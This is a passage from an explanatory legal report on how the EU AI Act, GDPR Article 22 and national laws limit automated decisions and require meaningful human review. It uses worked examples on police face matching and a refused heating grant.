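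Expecting to have to justify a decision can make people more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But the effect depends on what people have to justify. If officials must write a page each time they depart from the system's score but nothing when they follow it, following it is safest for them. To encourage careful decisions, an office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agreed with the system.

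Green's worry about faulty algorithms remains even where accountability works well. A provider might list "human review" in its risk management file as the measure that reduces the two-point age gap, and a deployer might do the same in its impact assessment. Both would be claiming that review will reduce a particular harm, and that claim needs evidence as well as accountability. If nobody has tested whether people like Ines find the affected applicants, the provider should treat the gap as unreduced.

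## Decisions the Act bans or reserves to people

Because overseers miss many errors, legislators may prefer not to let a machine make certain decisions at all. The AI Act does this for only a few decisions, most of which concern crime prediction or identifying people by their faces and other physical features. For these, it either bans the use of AI or requires a person to make or confirm the decision. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the other binding rules only start in December 2027.

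### Bans that apply whoever decides

Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, meaning AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. It covers companies as well as public authorities.

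*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, describes a town that uses AI to score its residents' trustworthiness. Residents lose points for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day or doing too little volunteering, and those with low scores lose public benefits. The town violates the ban if the score plays a "sufficiently important role" in the final decision (paragraph 161), even if an official reads every file and signs every withdrawal. To comply, the official would have to give the score only minor weight, which would leave the town little reason to produce it.

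Another of the Commission's examples closely resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority scores parents for suspected fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and demands repayment. The Commission considers this social scoring, so the Act now bans at least part of what went wrong in the Netherlands, even if a caseworker approves the decision.

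The ban does not cover every score. A bank may rate Elena's creditworthiness from her income and debts, as long as it complies with consumer protection law and uses only relevant data. A welfare agency may estimate the risk of fraud from data relevant to the benefit, but not from the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A supermarket manager may not use such a system to find out which cashiers are bored, even if the manager, not the system, decides what to do about it.

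### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The police may not, for instance, use a program that ranks residents by how likely they are to commit burglary, using only their age, address and debt.

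The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In one of the European Commission's examples, the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark web chats about buying weapons. The police may then use AI to combine data on the movements of the suspects' cars with location-based crime forecasts. If the police had instead used a program to produce a list of suspicious people and looked for facts afterwards, the exception would not have covered producing the list.

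A prediction can also fall outside the ban if, for some other reason, it is not based solely on profiling. The Commission assesses this case by case. The ban does not cover predictions about companies, administrative offences or places. A map of streets where burglaries are likely is lawful under this article, but a program that adds a street's risk to a resident's profile assesses a person and may violate the ban.

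Private companies can also violate the ban, for example by predicting crimes on behalf of the police. A shop that profiles customers only to protect its own business generally does not. A police system that falls outside the ban because it supports a human assessment counts as high-risk and will have to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

### Live identification by the police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, gait or other features with a database. Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from doing this live in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

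- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious offences in Annex II, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

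Police may carry out such searches only if their member state has passed a law permitting them, and that law may permit fewer searches than the Act does. Denmark is not bound by the Act's rules on police use of these systems, and Ireland is not fully bound, because of their special positions under the EU treaties (recitals 40 and 41).

The police must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it before they use it. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each search after checking that it is necessary and proportionate. Each search must be limited in duration, area and the people sought. The police must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. According to the European Commission, the police may not scan a street for general crime prevention, because that would mean constantly monitoring everyone there.

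In an emergency, the police may start using the system before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They may also postpone registering the system, but Article 5(2) has no such exception for the fundamental rights assessment.

Article 5(3) prohibits any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and is based solely on the system's output. The court's authorisation to search for a suspect therefore does not permit an arrest based solely on the system's identification.

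These rules do not cover passport gates, which only verify that travellers are who they claim to be, or border crossing points, which the Act does not treat as publicly accessible. They also stop applying once there is a significant delay between filming and identification. The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. For example, scanning visitors as they enter a concert is live identification, but searching the recording after a fight is not.

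### Confirmation by two people

Article 14(5) applies to both live and later identification. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, a deployer may not act on or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the football club in the earlier example recognises a banned fan at the gate, two stewards must each confirm the match before anyone turns him away.

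To limit the burden, Recital 73 allows the two people to include the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to record their checks automatically in its logs. But checking "separately" must involve more than two clicks on the same screen, because a second steward who sees that the first has approved the match may agree without checking it.

The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum systems where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force can't decide this for itself. Still, the exception covers authorities whose mistakes can deprive someone of their liberty, but not the club, which can only refuse entry. Urgency may justify this difference during a terrorist attack, but hardly when officers search last month's recordings. Article 14(5) does not specify whether one person must still verify each match when the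 requirement for two is lifted.

### Searching recordings later

From December 2027, Article 26(10) will regulate searches of recordings for a person suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must request authorisation in advance, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The article only requires them to request authorisation within that time, although the European Commission's summary refers to obtaining it. Authorisation can come from a court or from an administrative body whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Unlike the rule on live searches, Article 26(10) does not expressly require the administrative body to be independent.

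If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Every search must be linked to a crime, criminal proceedings, the threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Article 26(10) also prohibits the police from taking adverse legal decisions based solely on the search output. They must record each use in the police file and submit annual reports to the supervisory authorities. Member states may pass stricter laws.

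The police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. For example, if a shop's camera films a robber without a mask, officers may compare his face with their database to find his name without asking a court. They need authorisation if they then want to trace him through a month of station recordings.

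This exception makes sense because it speeds up investigations, but it means no judge considers whether the search is justified when that check might be most useful. Before the first identification, the police may have no evidence against the man except his resemblance to the robber. The ban on decisions based solely on the system's output still protects him.

### Judges, and the force of a recital

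AI that helps judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, is high-risk under Annex III. Recital 61 says such tools may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". No article in the Act repeats this rule.

An article creates duties that authorities can enforce. A recital can't create such duties or override the wording of an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles. If a member state let a program decide disputes over parking fines without a judge, no authority could penalise it merely for disregarding recital 61.

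A driver who lost such a case could argue that Article 14, read in light of recital 61, requires a judge to make the final decision as part of effective oversight of a judicial AI system. The argument is plausible because Article 14 links oversight to the risks and context of use, and Annex III describes systems that *assist* courts. But Article 14 contains no general duty to approve outputs, so a court would have to infer a lot from it. The driver would probably do better to invoke the fundamental right to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal.

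### The provisions and their dates

| Provision | What it bans or requires | Main exception or limit | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5(1)(c), social scoring | Banned even if a person decides, where the AI score is important enough | Lawful evaluation for a specific, legitimate purpose | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(d), crime prediction | Banned if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime | 2 February 2025 |
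| Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) to (7), live identification by police | Banned except for listed purposes; a court or independent authority must authorise each use; no adverse legal decision solely on the output | In an emergency, police may request authorisation within 24 hours of starting | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14(5), biometric matches | Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Police, migration, border control and asylum, where the law considers this disproportionate | 2 December 2027 |
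| Article 26(10), later searches by police | Authorisation for targeted searches; no adverse legal decision solely on the output | No authorisation needed to first identify a potential suspect | 2 December 2027 |
| Recital 61, judging | The final decision should remain human | Not binding | No date of its own |

The European Parliament and Council did not change the wording of Articles 14(5) and 26(10) in 2026. Under the exemption for older systems, a police force that keeps using an unmodified system from 2026 has until 2 August 2030 to comply with these articles. A football club with such a system may never have to comply.

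### A face match from alert to arrest

Suppose in March 2028 the police are looking for Viktor, a suspect in the armed robbery of a jeweller's shop. An informant says he will leave the city by train on Friday afternoon. National law permits live identification in such cases and has kept the two-person rule. The police have a newly released system.

A judge must first decide whether the search is necessary. It probably isn't if Viktor could leave from only one platform and officers with a photograph could watch it. But this station has twenty platforms, so the judge authorises a search of the main hall from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m., with only Viktor's face in the database. This decision protects the 30,000 people who will walk past the cameras from a wider or longer search, but it doesn't establish whether a particular match is correct.

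At 4:10 p.m., the system matches Viktor's photograph with Daniel, a commuter. If it wrongly matches one passer-by in 10,000, it will flag about three innocent people that afternoon and correctly flag at most one person, Viktor. An alert is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though the system is right about 99.99% of the innocent people it scans. An operator who knows only the 99.99% figure may trust the alert far too much.

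Two people now have to confirm the match. The operator checks the images for differences the system may have missed, such as the shape of an ear, and must be free to conclude that the picture is too blurred to tell. A colleague then does the same without knowing the operator's answer. Either can reject the match, but they can't tell from the images whether Daniel has robbed anyone.

The officers may not even stop Daniel because of the match until both people have confirmed it, since Article 14(5) covers any "action or decision". Article 5(3) covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect. If national law had dropped the two-person rule, an officer could probably approach Daniel and ask his name because of the alert. It is less clear whether the officer could also force him to wait for an identity check, because that may count as an adverse legal effect, as an arrest certainly does.

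The officer on the platform can collect information that the cameras can't. She might notice that Daniel is ten centimetres shorter than Viktor, or phone his employer and learn that he was at work during the robbery. To justify an arrest, she should look for something that identifies him as Viktor or connects him to the crime, such as a document in Viktor's name or a stolen watch. National criminal procedure law determines how much evidence she needs.

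Suppose she finds nothing either way, and Daniel has no documents with him. The police could argue that two trained people compared the faces, so an arrest would not rest solely on the system's output. Daniel's lawyer could reply that they examined only the pair of images the system had selected, and that it selected Daniel because he looks like Viktor. The lawyer has the better argument, because human confirmation can catch obvious mistakes but provides little independent evidence when the system has searched thousands of strangers for a resemblance.

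The risk is greater when the police search a database of two million photographs for an unknown robber. A larger database is more likely to contain an innocent person who closely resembles him, and the human reviewers may mistake that person for the robber too.

### Whether a token reviewer is enough

A police force might try to satisfy these rules by having an officer glance at each result and click "confirm". The decision would no longer be fully automated, so the force could claim it did not rest "solely" on the machine.

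The wording does not support this, because "solely" in Article 5(1)(d) refers to the basis of the prediction, not to whether a person took part. A prediction made from someone's age, address and debts still rests solely on a profile after an officer signs it, because the signature adds no facts. Articles 5(3) and 26(10) likewise refer to the basis of the decision.

In paragraph 202, the European Commission addresses attempts to get around the ban on crime prediction. Anything a police force adds to the profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take the prediction outside the ban. The Commission also expects the overseers to assess the output meaningfully and ensure that it is based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

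The Commission considers the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* potentially relevant to the human assessment in Article 5(1)(d), although the case concerned the automated screening of airline passengers under a different law. The Court required a person to review every positive match individually by non-automated means, using objective criteria, to find false matches and prevent discrimination. A reviewer who only repeats the system's answer would not meet that standard. It would be sensible to apply the same standard to face matches, because clicking to confirm the system's answer adds just as little there.

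Two of the Commission's examples are less strict. It would allow a system that classifies someone's behaviour in a crowd as dangerous if a person meaningfully reviews the classification before anyone acts. But Article 5(1)(d) requires a human assessment that is *already* based on facts, and here the person gets involved only after the system has singled someone out. The Commission can reply that the behaviour is itself a verifiable fact, so the prediction doesn't rest solely on profiling. That reply works if the reviewer sees a man drawing a knife, but not if the system flags him for walking nervously.

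In the other example, a judge deciding on pre-trial detention uses a risk tool trained on criminal histories and on factors such as age group, income and employment status. The Commission considers this lawful because the judge must assess whether there are valid legal grounds for detention. But evidence that the accused committed one robbery does not establish that he will commit another. If the judge has little other information about the risk of reoffending, the tool's profile could largely determine the judge's assessment of that risk, even though the judge formally makes the decision.

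Token review may therefore be unlawful but hard to prove. An officer might write in a police file that they "compared and confirmed" each match, and the entry would look the same whether the check took five minutes or two seconds. Inspectors could check the time spent and the facts the officer recorded, and compare the number of confirmations with the expected number of false alerts. About three in four alerts at the station are false, so a force that confirms every match over many such searches is almost certainly not checking them properly.

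The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that these guidelines are not binding either, so courts may also interpret "solely" differently. There is little enforcement to learn from, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported about a year after the bans took effect that no authority had announced any action under them.

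### Decisions the Act does not reserve

The Act contains no general rule against full automation in the areas where most people are likely to encounter high-risk AI. As far as the Act is concerned, a system may do all of the following without a person approving each decision:

- reject a job applicant;
- refuse a loan;
- refuse or stop a public benefit;
- mark an exam or refuse a place at a university;
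- reject an asylum application.

The Act requires only human oversight in these cases. For asylum, the two-person rule covers only biometric identification, and the law may waive it. Nobody has to confirm an AI system's assessment that an asylum seeker would be safe in her home country, although two people may have to confirm that her face matches a photograph.

The bans can still make particular systems in these areas unlawful. The European Commission considers it social scoring if a public labour agency uses unrelated data, such as marital status or addiction, to decide who gets employment support. The Commission compares this with Poland's former system for profiling the unemployed. Article 5 would not stop the agency from automating the decision if it used only relevant data and treated people proportionately.

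The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. It therefore does not require a person to decide whether a weapon fires, and an intelligence service that scans faces solely for national security does not need the authorisation that the police need. But if the police borrow a military system to look for a robber, the Act applies to that use (recital 24).

There is little sign that the list of bans will soon cover these decisions. The European Commission consulted member states and the public in 2025 for its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states present at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list, mainly because there was too little experience with it. Just over 10% of the 547 respondents to the public consultation proposed further bans, including one on AI in migration management.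 The Commission concluded that the migration proposal did not meet the threshold for a ban. It will keep monitoring emotion recognition in migration, which remains high-risk but lawful under the Act.

Adding a ban to Article 5 requires legislation, unlike adding to Annex III. Before proposing a ban, the Commission considers whether an unlisted practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and whether other EU law leaves a gap. A proposal to ban fully automated hiring or benefits decisions might meet the first condition but not the second, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts solely automated decisions.

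## Limits on automated decisions in data protection and national law

The AI Act lets a system refuse a benefit without human approval, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does not. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied to public authorities and private companies since May 2018. It covers any software that processes personal data, including simple programs that do not count as AI.

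Much of the software used to decide benefits is simple. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes systems that European authorities have used for housing benefit, unemployment benefit and social assistance. They apply if-then rules, such as paying anyone whose income is below a set limit. The AI Act does not cover a program if people wrote all its rules, but Article 22 of the GDPR does.

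The limits on automated administrative decisions come mostly from data protection law and national law. Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, points out that the AI Act was not written as a framework for such decisions.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation that makes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if the person never objects.

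A *decision* can be a formal act, such as a letter refusing a loan, but the Court has also applied the word to the calculation of a credit score.

A decision is based *solely on automated processing* if no person has a meaningful influence on the result. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that token human involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Under these guidelines, the refusal of Elena's loan is still solely automated if the bank's loan officer signs whatever the system proposes.

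The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam took a similar view in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It found that several of the companies' processes were automated decisions. According to Biber, these included assigning rides, calculating prices, scoring the probability of fraud and deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber argued that its staff reviewed suspected fraud before deactivating an account, but the court was not convinced that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

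A refusal of housing benefit has a *legal effect* because it determines what the claimant is entitled to. Recital 71's examples of *similarly significant* effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Article 22 therefore covers the supermarket's ranking program if it sends out rejections by itself, but it doesn't normally cover a program that recommends films.

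### The exceptions and the right to a human reviewer

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A benefits office will normally need the second exception. It has no contract with claimants, and consent must be freely given, which is hard to establish when the office controls money the claimant needs for rent. Employers have a similar difficulty with consent. Banks more often rely on the contract exception, but they have to show that automation is necessary and not merely cheaper. The data protection authorities consider automation unnecessary if the bank could use an effective method that intrudes less on people's privacy.

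When an organisation relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision (Article 22(3) GDPR). A human reviews the decision only if the person asks, and the review may leave it unchanged. If a bank automatically refuses 4,000 applicants a month and 2% of them request a review, an employee checks only 80 of the refusals.

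For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" but does not list them. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards that should exist in every case, but recitals are not binding. A benefit claimant's right to human intervention therefore depends mainly on the national law that authorised the automation, and may be weaker than the right a bank customer has under the GDPR itself.

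Article 22(4) adds a restriction for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An automated decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or the processing serves a substantial public interest on the basis of law. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

Marchetti writes that EU law requires human involvement when EU bodies use AI to make individual decisions, and cites Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act. That puts it too strongly. Article 22 permits full automation when an exception applies, and Article 14 requires only that a person be able to step in. (For the EU's own institutions, a separate regulation contains a nearly identical rule to Article 22.)

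### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the case as OQ, on the basis of such information. OQ then asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

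In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on such decisions. The lender might owe one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If an employee at the lender formally signed the refusal, Article 22 might not bind anyone.

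A score that counts as a decision may still be lawful under one of the exceptions. The Court left it to the German court to determine whether a provision of German data protection law authorised the scoring, but indicated serious doubts about whether that provision was compatible with the GDPR.

The judgment does not specify how strong the reliance must be. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. A bank that refuses 98 out of 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies strongly on them. It is less clear whether a court would find the same of a bank that refuses 70 out of 100, especially if staff had other good reasons for many of those refusals.

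It is also unsettled how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to an organisation that produces the score itself, as Elena's bank does. The bank knows how its own system works, so there is no gap between scorer and lender. But the person refused needs just as much protection from an employee who merely repeats the score when it comes from the bank's own system. A court could reach the same result without SCHUFA by finding that the employee had no meaningful influence on the decision.

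If courts apply the test more widely, how often overseers override the system will become important evidence. A low rate shows that the final result nearly always matches the system's output, though it does not prove that officials defer to the system. The organisation would then need to explain what its staff contribute.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person may learn

In the second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR how the check had worked. That provision entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. After years of proceedings before Austrian authorities and courts, CK still had no satisfactory answer.

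In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result (case C-203/22). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person would not understand it.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. The bank, for example, could tell Elena how far the result would have changed without her missed payment. The company must still describe truthfully what it did with the data.

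A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law may not decide in advance that the company's interest always prevails.

### Police decisions and self-learning systems

The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR when the police process data to prevent or investigate crime. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision.

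Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive has no exception for contract or consent, which makes sense because suspects do not negotiate terms with the police. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it expressly requires the authorising law to include at least a right to human intervention. It also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Because it is part of a directive, people mostly rely on the national laws that implement it.

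These laws already apply, whereas the AI Act's rule on later biometric searches does not apply until December 2027. If officers arrested Daniel, the commuter in the earlier example, solely because a computer had matched his face in old recordings, they could be breaking national law today.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the Court of Justice examined the kind of system the police may use, as well as whether a person reviews its results. A Belgian human rights association had challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. Under the directive, a national unit checks these data against databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

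In June 2022, the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It had figures showing that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were not confirmed by manual review. It held that the criteria must be fixed in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review.

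The Court's second reason was that it may be impossible to understand why such a program flagged a particular passenger. Without knowing that, the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court.

The two reasons lead to different limits. Suppose engineers train a model on past cases, officials approve it, and it then stays unchanged for a year. The first reason hardly applies, because the model no longer alters its own criteria, but it may be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. A narrow reading of the judgment would allow this model, while a reading that emphasises the right to a remedy would allow it only if the unit could explain its matches. The judgment concerns passenger data, so it does not ban self-learning systems in every field, but the argument about remedies applies equally to other decisions that people can challenge in court.

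### The proposal to amend Article 22

The 2026 amendment of the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate proposal within the same "Digital Omnibus" package, but the legislators have not adopted them.

The Commission wants to reword Article 22 so that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, likewise objected that the text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

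Changing "prohibited unless" to "allowed only where" could matter in court, even though the two phrases are logically equivalent and the list of situations stays the same. Judges tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a company could argue that a list of permitted cases need not be interpreted that way. The change would also make it harder to describe Article 22 as a right.

The more practical change is that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make it. A bank with enough staff to assess every application could then automate every decision without having to explain why its staff were not a suitable alternative. Under the proposed recital, a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. The bank would therefore mainly have to compare automated methods with each other, rather than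 with assessment by its staff.

The Council seems to accept only part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its recital 38 keeps the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If that point survives, the right will sound the same, but banks and other companies will find the contract exception easier to use.

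The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). White's summary of the agreed changes does not mention Article 22, so automated decisions were probably not among the main points of dispute (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

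Parliament has not yet settled its position. Its industry and civil liberties committees published a joint draft in June, which largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February, and negotiations can begin only after that. The heads of state and government had asked for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026, which is no longer realistic.

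The current Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026. Even if the legislators adopted the Commission's text, the reform would change little for public benefits, because benefits offices rely on authorisation by law, not contracts. The Council's June draft would postpone any matching changes to the Law Enforcement Directive.

### How national laws draw the line

Article 22 lets national law authorise automated decisions, so member states can largely decide which ones to allow. Some of their rules depend on whether a decision involves discretion, the freedom the law leaves a decision-maker to choose between several lawful outcomes. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, gives the example of an inspector who finds rotten fruit in a shop and may close it, fine the owner or publicise the finding. Choosing among these measures is discretion. Deciding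 whether the fruit is rotten also takes judgement, but of a different kind, because it concerns whether the conditions for acting are met.

| Country | Rule | Where it draws the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | Full automation only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment |
| Italy | Law 132/2025 | AI may support a public body or a court, but a person decides |
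| France | Constitutional Council, 2018 | Full automation only if the authority controls the algorithm and can explain it |
| Estonia | Draft amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act | Certain software may exercise discretion by choosing among options listed in advance |

**Germany** allows a program to issue a decision if the law dictates the result once the facts are known, but not if the official may choose the result. Automation is also banned where the authority has a "margin of assessment", meaning that courts accept its judgement on whether a condition is met. Covilla notes that German law recognises such a margin only in specific cases.

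The German rule depends on whose judgment is legally final, which does not always match how difficult the question is. For example, if a law says that an authority *must* pay in cases of "hardship", the authority has no discretion, and courts will normally review its view of hardship in full. Section 35a would then not prevent a program from making the decision, provided another legal provision allowed it, even though judging hardship can be harder than making many discretionary choices.

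Section 35a restricts only decisions issued entirely by machine, so an official may still use software to analyse the facts of a discretionary case. This is a reply to critics cited by Covilla, who object that the rule is too strict because automation could help with discretionary cases that involve complicated facts.

In **Italy**, Law 132/2025 has been in force since October 2025. Article 14 lets public bodies use AI to support their decisions, but the person in charge keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible, whether or not the decision involves discretion. Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. This makes binding roughly what recital 61 of the AI Act says about judges.

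The Italian law is stricter than the German one for simple decisions made by AI, but it does not cover software that is not AI, such as a program that applies an income limit written by officials. An Italian official, like a German one, could sign a recommendation without reading it, and the law's emphasis on responsibility would then mainly determine who is to blame.

**France** asks whether the authority understands and controls its software. In June 2018, the Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed public authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Members of parliament had argued that the authorities would be giving up their power to decide. The Council disagreed, because officials would define the rules and criteria in advance, and upheld the law on several conditions:

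- the authority tells the person that an algorithm made the decision, and explains its main features on request;
- if it cannot disclose those features, for example for reasons of secrecy, it may not rely on the algorithm alone;
- the algorithm does not use sensitive data;
- if the person lodges an administrative appeal, the authority does not decide it by algorithm alone.

The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The Court of Justice's later ruling on passenger data sets a similar limit. Both rulings leave open whether models that were trained once and then frozen are allowed. In France, the duty to explain each case in detail would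 probably exclude at least the more opaque of these models.

**Estonia** considered going furthest, with a draft that would have allowed "expert systems", which apply knowledge that people have encoded as rules, to make discretionary decisions. Internal guidelines would have listed the alternatives the system could consider. For Covilla's inspector, they might have specified a fine for one rotten crate and closure for ten. Officials would have exercised discretion only when writing the guidelines, not when deciding a particular shopkeeper's case.

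According to Covilla, Estonian scholars criticised the draft for excluding machine learning and for ignoring cases in which human judgement is essential. Both criticisms have some basis. A list of options makes the system predictable, but no list can cover every circumstance, such as a shopkeeper's refrigerator failing the night before an inspection.

Spanish law has no comparable limit. Its provision on automated administrative acts does not mention discretion, and Covilla infers from this that authorities may automate discretionary decisions too. Covilla also reads SCHUFA as permitting automated discretionary decisions if there are safeguards. That reads a lot into the case, which was about a private credit agency and did not examine what a public authority may do with its discretion.

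### One refused benefit under three laws

Suppose Marta, who lives in Germany, applies in March 2028 for a one-off €600 grant towards her heating bill. The authority must pay if her net income is below €1,900 a month. Above that limit, it *may* pay in cases of particular hardship. Marta earns €1,950 and explains that she has just had to replace a broken boiler. A program refuses her application overnight.

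This invented grant falls outside the Social Code, so Section 35a applies. For most social benefits, a separate German rule allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

If the program only compares Marta's income with the limit, it isn't an AI system, and the AI Act does not apply. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions do apply, because the refusal has a legal effect and no person took part in it. The authority therefore needs a law that authorises the automation and contains safeguards. If such a law gives claimants the right to have an official review the refusal, the GDPR permits the decision.

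Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act does not allow a fully automated decision where the authority has discretion. Suppose Marta, whose boiler is broken, applies for a benefit, and a program establishes that she earns €50 too much to qualify automatically. If the law also lets the authority grant the benefit in cases of hardship, an official would have to consider the boiler before refusing her.

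If the authority buys an AI system that estimates hardship from claimants' rent, debts and repair bills, the system is high-risk under the AI Act. The authority then has all the duties of a public deployer, but the Act still allows the system to refuse her by itself. The GDPR also permits this under the same authorising law. Section 35a still prohibits it, because a better estimate of hardship does not remove the authority's discretion. Only a more specific law that clearly overrides Section 35a could lift that prohibition.

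The authority might respond by having an official sign each refusal. If she signs 300 an hour, she has 12 seconds for each one.

| How the authority refuses Marta | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | Section 35a and German rules on discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A simple program applies the income limit; a law authorises automation with safeguards | Does not apply | Allowed | Not allowed, because nobody has considered hardship |
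| An AI system also judges hardship; the same law authorises it | Allowed, with the high-risk duties | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The same AI system, but no law authorises automation | Allowed, with the high-risk duties | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| An official signs the AI system's refusals in 12 seconds each, without an authorising law | Allowed only if oversight is still effective, which is doubtful | Probably not allowed, because her part is not meaningful | Section 35a may not apply, but the refusal is unlawful if she did not exercise her discretion |
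| An official reads the file, considers the boiler and decides | Allowed, with the high-risk duties | Does not restrict the decision | Allowed |

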